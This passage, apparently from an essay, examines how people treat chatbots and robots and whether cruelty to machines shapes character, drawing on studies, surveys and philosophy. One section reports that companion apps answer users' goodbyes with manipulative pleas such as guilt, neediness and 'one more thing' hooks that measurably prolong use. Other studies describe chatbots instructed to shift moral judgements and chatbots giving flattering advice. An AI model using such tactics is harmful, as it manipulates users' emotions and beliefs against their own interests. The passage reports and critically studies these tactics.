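The children learned the word "bungo" quickly, and most used it beyond the machine they learned it from, but how they used it depended on the listener. They said it matter-of-factly to the second character, often interrupting it. Eleven of the thirteen who said it to a parent did so playfully, and several parents described it as an inside joke. One girl smiled and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying the word on her. Two children were annoyed and wanted their parent to stop. Most of the children waited patiently for the researcher to finish each very slow question, then answered it.

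Hiniker told GeekWire that the children had taken the socially safe route with a stranger by not interrupting. University of Washington (2021) presented the result as a sign that parents might not need to worry about Siri and Alexa making children bossier. The difference between how the children behaved with their parents and with the stranger seems too large to be chance, even with so few children. But every child met the researcher last, and she asked formal questions rather than chatting, so boredom or the interview itself may account for part of the difference. The parents had also watched the training and were imitating the character when they slowed down, which almost invited the joke.

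A child who says "bungo" to her mother with a grin has shown that she learned a word and made a game of it. A change in her disposition would make her readier to interrupt people, or less patient when they speak slowly, even in situations where nobody had taught her the word. The children's behaviour with the stranger is evidence against such a change, since they went back to letting an adult finish after several minutes of cutting a machine short. The word also wasn't unkind. It was a password the character had asked for, so children who used it were cooperating, and the experiment could not show what happens to a child who gets used to shouting at a device.

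Hiniker and colleagues conclude that designers should keep machines recognisably different from people, for example by giving them robotic voices, because the children seemed to care about the distinction. This advice is in tension with the "please" settings, which prompt a child to address a speaker as though it could appreciate good manners. If children already talk to machines in one way and people in another, a machine that sounds and reacts like a person could weaken the distinction that kept them from saying "bungo" to the stranger.

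Hiniker and colleagues describe their study as a first step, with few children, one session and a contrived word. Hiniker told GeekWire that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways. Detecting such changes would take a longer study. Researchers could randomly assign families to speakers that do or don't reward "please" for a year, then record how the children speak to a younger sibling or a shop assistant when no speaker is in the room.

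## Chatbots that ask users to stay, and users who resist a model's retirement

Researchers wrote Nao's plea to stay on as part of an experiment. Some commercial chatbots make similar pleas to customers, and their makers may earn more from subscriptions and advertising if those customers stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied such pleas on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support.

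### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched stored conversations for sixty expressions such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companion chatbots. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

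The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond to goodbyes. They describe their material as 1,200 "real farewells", but no customers took part. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative.

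They put 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies in this category, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 27 per cent of Character.ai's and 14 per cent of Chai's, an average of 37 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companion chatbots do not have to reply this way. The researchers do not know whether the other companies intended such replies or whether they resulted from the models' training. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and some may have made theirs possessive on purpose.

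### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults chat online for fifteen minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. Each person then sent a prewritten goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Five used tactics from the apps, and the sixth was an ordinary goodbye. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time people stayed afterwards |
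|---|---|---|
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested |
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The most effective was a remark that Jessie wanted to say "one more thing", after which people sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the ordinary goodbye. The reply closest to Nao's plea, in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user and begged them not to leave, had the smallest effect on how long people stayed.

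Afterwards, participants rated how guilty, angry and curious the reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers calculated how much of the extra time and messages each feeling explained. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". Anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, probably because people wrote a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

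The guilt result may not apply to regular users. As the researchers point out, guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and the participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. That comparison can't show how a plea affects someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

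Politeness may also have kept people talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written again after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. One told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." Another offered to come back after eight in the evening, although Jessie had just described grabbing them by the arm. But the sample excludes people who left without replying, and the researchers did not include politeness among the feelings they measured, so it is unclear how much of the extra time it explains.

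In one experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the exchanges and imagined being the user. Those who saw the needy or restraining reply were more inclined to stop using the app than those who saw a neutral one. The hint at something more, the tactic that had kept people longest, did not have this effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

### The protests over GPT-4o

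ChatGPT users have resisted a model's retirement without the chatbot having to ask them to stay. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew it from most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. According to the Daily Dot, he also said that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

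On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, but that newer models now offered more control over warmth and tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but it did not give this as a reason for the retirement in the January announcement.

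Users had different reasons for defending GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent said they relied on it for work or other tasks. One person had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the loss a blow to business. Others objected to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

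Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Thirty-one per cent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. A single post could give two reasons.

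None of these reasons is that retirement would be bad for GPT-4o itself. The closest category in Wu's analysis covers demands about the rights and welfare of humans, users or AI, and contains only 6 per cent of the posts clear enough to analyse. Explicit appeals on the model's behalf were therefore probably rare. But another OpenAI model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far reported accuracy checks only for how it sorted the reasons, using 200 posts. Some people may also have cared about GPT-4o itself but argued from users' rights because they thought OpenAI was more likely to listen.

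Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface after the retirement, which provides a rough test of what the protesters wanted. Someone who wanted only the model's survival might have been reassured, yet posting was heaviest around the retirement date. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were building their own versions through the interface, which suggests that they wanted to go on talking to it. The test is imperfect because fans considered the developers' base version less communicative, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). OpenAI removed the chattier version from the interface four days after the retirement, so people who saw that version as their companion had reason to worry about its survival as well as their own loss.

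Attachment can also result from how a company trains its model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. The paper treats the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That may fit the person who lost Rui, but it is less convincing for the professional whose work depended on GPT-4o. Someone can also grieve for the old model and be right that its replacement is worse.

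### What people think of deleting or insulting a chatbot

The protesters were a small and committed group. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the wider public in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, with a sample of 589 Americans chosen to match the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated twelve AI-related actions, drawn at random from one of two lists of fifty, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Each action received about seventy ratings.

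| Action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| Apologising to an AI for confusing instructions | 5.25 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 |
| Deleting a personal companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| Overloading a personal AI to see whether it will break | 3.16 |
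| Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant | 2.82 |

Eriksson and colleagues call it a paradox that people approve of thanking an AI but accept ending one that asks to live. The two judgements are compatible if people think chatbots have no feelings but courtesy is still a good habit. The low rating for insults is more puzzling, since an insulted assistant keeps working, while a deleted companion is gone.

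The researchers tried to explain the ratings by asking whether each action was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These qualities predicted most of the differences between actions, but they predicted this one poorly. The researchers' formula for the treatment of AI gives about 4.2 for deleting the companion and 3.9 for insulting the assistant, a gap of 0.3, whereas the gap in the actual ratings was 1.9. The list did not include cruelty or rudeness. People may have disapproved of the insults because of what they suggest about the person who makes them, though the researchers did not ask about this. The wording may also have contributed, since it described a single deletion but "consistently" insulting behaviour.

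### Telling the motives apart

A woman might open a companion app to delete her chatbot, read its plea for her to stay, and close the app without deleting the chatbot. She may feel sorry for it, dread being without it, think it rude to ignore a request, or want to hear a secret it has just hinted at, but an onlooker would see the same act in every case.

Pity for the chatbot would be the best evidence that a user who resists its retirement is compassionate. A friend could check by asking whether she would be content if the chatbot carried on without her, or if an identical replacement took its place. Real answers would rarely be clear-cut, but if she is worried mainly about the chatbot, she should accept the first outcome and hesitate over the second. If she fears losing its company, she should prefer the replacement, unless she values their shared history for its own sake.

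Fear of losing a chatbot is not a vice, but it is poor evidence of kindness. A psychiatrist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people also form strong feelings for cars and houses, and a psychologist said that losing GPT-4o could feel to some users like losing a friend. Such grief may show that a person is lonely or loyal, but it shows little about how they would treat someone who had nothing to offer them.

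Survey respondents rated thanking an assistant the most acceptable action, and it was among those they reported the most experience with, so one "thank you" hardly distinguishes a considerate person from anyone else. Persistent insults, unless they are jokes, are more informative because most people disapprove of them. But hostile words can come from concern for people. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" (roughly, its behaviour did not match human intentions well enough) and hoped it would die soon.

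When a chatbot manipulates a user into staying in a conversation, the feeling it exploits determines what her staying shows about her. Staying to hear a secret shows curiosity and has little to do with moral character. Staying because the chatbot says it needs her may show kindness, as may buying an accessory for a whimpering toy. If a company deliberately chose that plea, the choice is better evidence of its decision-makers' character than her staying is of hers.

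Leaving despite a plea may be equally innocent. Several people who discussed Jessie on Reddit called it clingy or possessive, and one compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide. For someone with that history, walking away could be practice in refusing emotional blackmail. Repetition makes this important to the view that the way people treat machines shapes their character. At the rate found on Replika, a user who says goodbye every evening would get about two manipulative replies a week. If she learns to ignore them, she may become less responsive to appeals for help or better at recognising manipulation, and only her later conduct toward people could show which.

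## Whether cruelty to machines carries over to people

Someone who often insults a chatbot or kicks a robot may become crueller to people. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument for expecting this, although he was writing about animals. He held that we have duties only to beings capable of reason, and so none to dogs. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to earn its keep does the dog no wrong but damages the humane feelings he needs in his dealings with people. He referred his students to William Hogarth's engravings of the stages of cruelty, which begin with children tormenting animals and lead to murder.

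In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that cruelty to an animal dulls a person's sympathy with its pain, which weakens a natural disposition that helps people treat one another well. Philosophers call this the indirect-duty argument, which holds that cruelty to a being we owe nothing is wrong because it damages our conduct toward people.

### From animals to robots

Kate Darling, who later ran the Hexbug experiment, applied Kant's argument to social robots in a 2012 paper on giving them legal protection. She observed that parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet do so partly to protect an expensive object, but also because they worry that a child who kicks something so lifelike might go on to kick a cat or another child. Darling suggested that the law could protect social robots much as it protects animals from abuse, even if robots have no inner life.

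Applied to machines, the argument has four premises:

1. People respond to social robots and chatbots with many of the feelings, words and gestures that they use with people.
2. Repeating a response strengthens the disposition behind it, even in someone who knows that the machine feels nothing.
3. A disposition strengthened in this way also governs how the person treats people.
4. It is wrong to make oneself crueller to people.

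It follows that habitual cruelty to machines is wrong, although we owe machines nothing. The argument applies only weakly to a single blow with a mallet, because one act is hardly a habit. Few people would reject the fourth premise, and the experiments with pleading robots provide some support for the first. Most of the dispute concerns the second and third, which are claims about psychology.

The argument rests on psychology, so its conclusion would change if the psychological facts were different. If insulting a robot every evening made a man gentler with his children, that would be a reason to insult it. Robert Sparrow avoids this difficulty by holding that cruelty to a robot shows vice whether or not it has any later effect.

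In *Sympathy for Dolores*, named after a robot in the television series *Westworld*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) explain in detail how a robot might corrupt its owner. They deny that robots have rights, but think that living with one gives people practice in virtue or vice. They worry about obedience as well as violence. People in authority usually need some wisdom or expertise, and have to answer to others for how they use their power. Anyone who owns a social robot has similar authority over it, and the robot obeys every order without question. They think the owner may come to feel entitled to such service, lose empathy and, at worst, abuse living creatures in the same way.

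Coeckelbergh had objected that earlier arguments from virtue did not explain why robots deserve consideration when other advanced machines do not. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that a social robot seems to recognise its user as a person, whereas a car does not. They add that abusing robots would not make anyone vicious if people did not anthropomorphise them. If so, carry-over should be strongest among people who see the machine as humanlike, which makes their argument easier to test. They acknowledge that the evidence is sparse and that long-term experiments are lacking.

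### Knowing that it is a machine

One objection is that people can tell a machine from a person and adjust their conduct. Lima and Morisseau cite a study by De Angeli and Brahnam of conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot. Users insulted it and made sexual remarks far more often, and more aggressively, than people do with one another. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. If so, these users already had separate standards for chatbots and people, much as a boxer can hit opponents at the gym without hitting people elsewhere. Similarly, the children who learned to say "bungo" to a cartoon character mostly didn't say it to a stranger.

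Cappuccio and colleagues consider a version of this objection that appeals to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a situation requires. They reply that moral habits form largely without our awareness or direct control, so knowing that a robot is a machine does not stop a habit from forming. Coeckelbergh's view that people acquire virtue through bodily performance supports this reply. Cappuccio and colleagues also argue that knowing the robot is a machine could make matters worse. A slave-owner might feel at least indirectly questioned by his slaves, but a robot's owner knows that it has no opinion of him, so he can enjoy his dominance without feeling responsible for anyone.

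This reply may show that people who shout at machines form a habit of doing so, but the argument works only if that habit also extends to people. A boxer forms habits too, but they remain tied to the ring, the gloves and an opponent who has agreed to fight.

One of Cappuccio and colleagues' examples also weakens their case. They imagine a worker who kicks walking robots all day to test their stability and comes to see them as mere machines. They do not blame this worker, who has never had a social relationship with the robots. But if habits form regardless of what a person believes, the kicking should harm the worker's character too. If seeing the robots as mere machines protects the worker, the same attitude should protect a man who swears at a smart speaker he regards as an appliance. The indirect-duty argument therefore works best for people who respond to a machine as a companion and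 mistreat it anyway.

### Whether the victim has to suffer

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that comparing robots with animals is misleading, including when asking how treating robots badly affects the way people treat one another, because animals can suffer and robots can't. On Kant's account, cruelty to a dog corrupts a person because he stifles his sympathy with its pain. Since a robot feels no pain, someone who kicks one may have no sympathy to stifle.

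Defenders of the argument can answer that the person's response matters more than its cause, because anyone who pities a whimpering robot must still override that pity to keep hitting it. Kant also applied his reasoning to things that do not suffer. In the same part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he condemned the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals and plants, because it weakens a feeling that promotes morality. That feeling is the love of beautiful things for their own sake, which is different from compassion, so the passage supports the form of the argument more than its application to robots.

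The claim that cruelty to machines carries over to people assumes that overriding pity for pretended pain dulls pity for real pain. People who watch many horror films may stop flinching at them but still be shocked by a road accident, because they have only become used to films. Similarly, someone who gets used to a whimpering robot may still pity a person in pain. Researchers could test this by measuring how people respond to a person in pain before and after they get used to the robot.

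### The machine as an outlet

Others suspect that cruelty to a machine could make people kinder by giving them a harmless outlet for anger. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) call the carry-over "relief" when doing something to an AI makes a person less likely to do it to people, and "practice" when it makes them more likely to. A man who comes home furious and berates a chatbot might then be calmer with his family, or he might learn that he can berate people too, because the chatbot never retaliates.

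The designer Luria thinks that objects that react to being hurt could give more relief than objects that do not. One of Luria's designs is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it and shakes harder with each additional tool until they all fall out. Luria has also proposed a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it.

An experiment that the psychologist Brad Bushman published in 2002 gives reason to doubt such designs. About 600 students received insulting comments on an essay, supposedly from another participant. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest did not hit anything. All of them could then blast the person with loud noise. The students who had thought about the person felt angriest and were the most aggressive. Those who had thought about fitness came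 next, and those who had not hit anything were the least aggressive.

Bushman's result is evidence against the idea that venting relieves anger, but it gives only limited support to the idea that venting is practice for cruelty. The students directed the noise at the person who had insulted them, so the experiment does not show that venting makes people harsher to a friend or a shop assistant. It also measured aggression only within minutes, and a punching bag, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer or plead. What the students thought about while punching made a difference too. Someone who rants to a chatbot about a colleague resembles the students who thought about their critic, but someone who swears at a chatbot for misreading a request is angry with the chatbot itself.

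Guingrich and Graziano conclude that mistreating AI is more likely to be practice for mistreating people than a way to relieve the urge, and they advise against encouraging it, especially in children. The advice is sensible, since there is little evidence that venting works. But their direct evidence for a practice effect comes mainly from studies of children with voice assistants and a finding that users of the chatbot Replika came to write more like it. Neither shows that an adult who is cruel to a machine becomes crueller to people.

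### Rudeness to assistants and rudeness to people

In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 adults to measure their general politeness and their politeness to digital assistants. They had expected the way people treat assistants to affect how they treat one another, but they found little reason to worry about adults, according to their university's account, BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). If ordering Siri about made people much ruder, those who were rudest to it should also have been ruder in general. A sample of 274 gives about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so the study would probably have found a strong connection.

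Gaskin went further, saying adults don't need to say "please" to an assistant. A comparison made at one time cannot establish that, because a slow change might not have appeared yet. The participants were also young adults whose habits had mostly formed before they used Siri, and both researchers thought a study of children would have different results. They thought they got their result because adults don't see current assistants as sufficiently like people, and predicted stronger effects from a robot with expressive eyes and a moving head. This fits the view of Cappuccio and colleagues that carry-over depends on anthropomorphism, but Burton and Gaskin did not test such a robot.

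In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people who use chatbots repeatedly may carry habits from those exchanges into conversations with one another, an effect they call "norm leakage". They reason that chatbots reply instantly, comply with requests and expose users to few consequences, while human manners developed among people who were accountable to each other. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires an experiment that controls how people treat an AI.

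Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came close to testing whether cruelty to machines carries over to people. In July 2025 they recruited Americans who supervised other people at work and randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT's answers and tell it to feel proud, blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Each participant used ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to discuss whether the company should tell its customers. After some unrelated questions, they wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting a safety test.

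A hidden request in the instructions to use the word "oblivious" revealed that nineteen people had pasted them into an AI. The analysis covered 151 emails, about 38 for each tone. Two raters who did not know the writers' groups scored the emails from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

| What raters scored in the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
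| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

All three differences were statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that the way adults treat an AI affects what they then write to a person, but it only weakly supports the view that treating machines badly makes people crueler. Bernays and colleagues report differences only between the people who blamed ChatGPT and those who praised it, and none between either group and the people who stayed neutral. Praising ChatGPT may therefore have made some people kinder without blame making anyone harsher. They also report no difference for the people who expressed anger, which should have had much the same effect as blame if practice in hostility were the cause.

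The procedure suggests other explanations. The researchers gave participants a definition and an example of the emotion they had to express, so those in the blame group had just studied how to blame when they read Jamie's confession, and they may have thought the researchers wanted more of the same. Raters also judged that ChatGPT improved its answers more for people who praised it than for people who stayed neutral, so the praisers may have been in a better mood because they got better help. Jamie did not exist, and everyone wrote to him within the same session. The experiment therefore shows a short-lived effect on the tone of an email rather than a change in character.

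A longer trial of whether cruelty to machines shapes character would raise an ethical problem, because assigning people to be cruel could make them worse. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people who already insult their chatbots and asking a randomly chosen half to be civil for six months. If practicing cruelty affects character, the people who stopped should become kinder than those who continued.

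### Effects of dealing with a machine at all

Most of the other recent experiments compare people who have dealt with a machine and people who have not, without assigning anyone to be cruel. The largest such study, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), reports two experiments with 4,171 Americans in total. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more by exploiting a partner who cooperates. They played ten rounds with a partner they were told was either a bot or a person, then ten more with a human stranger. The first partner was always a program that used one of four strategies: cooperate every time, never cooperate, choose at random or copy the participant's moves.

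People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the stranger afterwards. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of people who thought they had played a person (an odds ratio of 0.48), and in the second, about three quarters (0.74). If 60 per cent of people cooperated after playing a supposed person, an odds ratio of 0.74 would mean that about 53 per cent did so after playing a supposed bot. The first result is less reliable because people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that the stranger was a bot too. In the second experiment, the researchers paired strangers without regard to their earlier partners, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

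Harrell and Traeger think people feel less empathy toward a bot and that this lower empathy persists when they meet a person. In the second experiment, people who were about to play with a bot reported less empathy for their partner, and this explained part of their later reluctance to cooperate.

Participants exploited the cooperative bots more than the supposed people who played the same way, which is a mild form of mistreatment. But the researchers adjusted their results for how each participant had played in the first game, to isolate the effect of the partner. That adjustment largely removes any effect of the participant's own conduct, which is the effect we would expect if mistreating machines shapes character.

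One result also counts against the worry that obedient machines corrupt people. Participants whose first partner had always cooperated, whether they thought it was a bot or a person, cooperated more with the stranger than those whose partner had chosen at random. In the second experiment, this benefit was gone by the third round. But the evidence on helpful machines is mixed. In an experiment with 184 people, described in Guingrich and Graziano's 2024 review, those who believed that a helpful video game partner was a computer gave less to a stranger afterwards.

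Working with an AI may also make people harsher judges. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two studies with 1,261 people in total. Participants who had worked on a creative task with an AI rated another person's work lower than those who had worked with a supposed human, even when they believed the other person would never see the rating.

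Other experiments suggest that a humanlike machine can lower people's regard for humans. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an experiment by Kim and McGill in which some people watched a robot dance and others watched one move objects. Those who saw the dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers, though they had done nothing unkind to the robot. PsyPost reports on five main experiments that investigated similar effects with humanlike robots and customer-service chatbots. If these results hold up, designers who make a robot more humanlike so that people will treat it better could make some people treat other humans worse.

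These studies were short. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. This is modestly reassuring about compliant companions, but the required use added up to only three and a half hours, and nobody had to mistreat Replika.

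Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Cappuccio and colleagues would expect this pattern, but it rests on people's own impressions, and the researchers could not randomly assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike. Their measure of "impact" also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so a woman who thought the chatbot had made her a better listener would score as highly as one who thought it had made her irritable.

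A chatbot can also change people through what it tells them, which is separate from how they treat it. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. When it argued for leniency, ratings of how immoral the acts were fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were still lower two weeks later. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that people who received flattering advice about a conflict were less likely to say they should apologise.

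These results are not evidence that rudeness to machines leads to rudeness to people, since someone could be courteous to a chatbot throughout and still come away more lenient or more stubborn. But they do make such evidence harder to find. A man who berates a chatbot and gets an apology each time may become arrogant because of the apologies. To isolate the effect of the berating, researchers would have to give rude and polite users the same replies.

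### Violent video games

People have practised cruelty on harmless targets in video games for decades, and researchers have studied the effects for much longer than they have studied chatbots. Lima and Morisseau compare the two and say that scholars have largely reassessed early claims that such games make people violent.

In one of the more demanding tests, published in 2019, Simone Kühn and her colleagues randomly assigned adults to play either the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* or the non-violent game *The Sims 3* every day for two months, or to play neither. They measured aggression, empathy and other traits before, immediately after, and two months after this period, and found no significant change due to the violent game. The experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, so it could have missed a small effect, but it tested daily repetition, which researchers have hardly studied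 with robots and chatbots.

In the same year, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 which games they had been playing, and asked the same number of parents or carers how aggressively the teenagers had behaved in the past month. They judged how violent the games were by official age ratings rather than the players' opinions, and fixed their analysis before seeing the results so that they could not pick a favourable one. Teenagers who spent more time on violent games were no more aggressive. The study was correlational, so it could have missed an effect if, for instance, aggressive teenagers stayed out of trouble because they were at home playing.

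These findings are a serious problem for the third premise. A player who shoots hundreds of characters a night repeats a cruel act more often than almost anyone abuses a robot, and many of the characters scream. If repetition alone carried cruelty over to people, the effect should have been easier to find.

Defenders of the premise can point out that a game gives its players a role, a goal and a reason to attack, while someone who insults a chatbot speaks as himself and chooses his own words. Typing an insult to a chatbot is also physically the same as typing one to a colleague, whereas pressing a trigger is nothing like hitting a person. Lima and Morisseau note that people now often talk to one another through interfaces that closely resemble those of AI assistants, which may blur the difference between the two. The research on games may therefore be a better guide to smashing robots than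 to abusing chatbots.

### What the argument could justify

The legal protection Darling proposes for robots would restrict what owners may do with their own property, so its supporters would have to show that abusing robots endangers other people often enough to justify the restriction. The studies of adults do not show this. Someone deciding how to behave at home needs less evidence, since being civil to a chatbot takes almost no effort.

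Cappuccio and colleagues think that whether an act is vicious depends on its circumstances. They would judge a person who collects sex robots in order to torture them differently from one who does the same things to robots within a supervised programme for overcoming violent urges. They also think that good examples inspire people more than prohibitions do. For these reasons they do not propose bans, and prefer guidance for robot designers, codes of conduct for employers, and better examples in films and schools.

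Abusing a machine may also harm people without changing the abuser's character, if others are listening. Lima and Morisseau argue that when a man insults a female-voiced assistant in front of others, they will probably take his words as a comment on real women and may conclude that such talk is normal. But they doubt that assistants should scold such users, because people who feel controlled by a machine may become more defiant. Users would find it harder to dismiss an objection from a friend in the room.

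## Whether cruelty to a machine reveals a vice

Beating a robot may show something bad about a person even if it never makes him treat people worse. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can be real cruelty, which gives us a reason to criticise the person whatever he does afterwards.

Sparrow starts with a video that Boston Dynamics released in February 2015 to advertise Spot, a four-legged robot. A man kicks Spot hard in the side, and it staggers and recovers its footing. Many people who commented on the video felt sorry for Spot or called the kick cruel. Others did not, so Sparrow adds three imaginary cases that he expects to trouble more people. In the first, a man flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries out, and "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, a man who owns a white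 robot butler and a black one is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you, then sexually assaults it.

Sparrow thinks most people will see something wrong in each case, although the robots feel nothing and belong to the men who mistreat them. Sparrow argues that upsetting you isn't the only thing wrong with the former partner's act, because the act seems wrong even if you never hear of it, and if it were otherwise innocent, it would be unclear why it should upset you so much.

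Sparrow relies on virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses. He does not argue that cruelty to robots carries over to people, because researchers have argued for decades about whether violent media make people violent, and neither side persuades the other. In virtue ethics, virtues and vices include feelings and fantasies as well as deeds, so a cruel person enjoys the thought of causing pain even without the chance to cause any. Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the pleasure is enough to make the act vicious.

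This makes the judgement depend on what the person feels, which an onlooker often can't tell from seeing a kick. The man in the video, for example, was demonstrating Spot's balance. Sparrow, in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, discusses a woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and adds that some hostility to robots may be healthy when police and armies use them.

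The case of the two butlers is more convincing because it contains a comparison. A man could excuse beating a robot by his belief that robots feel nothing, but that belief doesn't explain why he beats only the black one. The obvious explanation is his attitude to black people. Similarly, the former partner's robot matters because it looks like a particular person. In both cases, the choice of robot is better evidence of character than the violence.

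Another difficulty is that people enjoy a lot of fictional violence in crime novels, films and games. Sparrow accepts that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical, which would make many ordinary readers and players a little vicious. He could narrow the claim by saying that most of them enjoy the puzzle or the chase rather than the victim's pain. But people who mistreat robots can say the same. The design students who laughed as they hammered a Microbug, for example, may have been enjoying the absurdity of the task.

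### Why kindness might not count

Sparrow holds the asymmetry thesis, that cruelty to a robot shows vice but kindness to a robot does not show virtue. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", cuddles it and gives it "treats", and he finds nothing in this to admire. He allows that people might become kinder by practising on a robot, but he does not count the practice itself as kindness. He had not run an experiment to see how many people agree, but audiences at his talks suggested that many do, and he thinks they are right.

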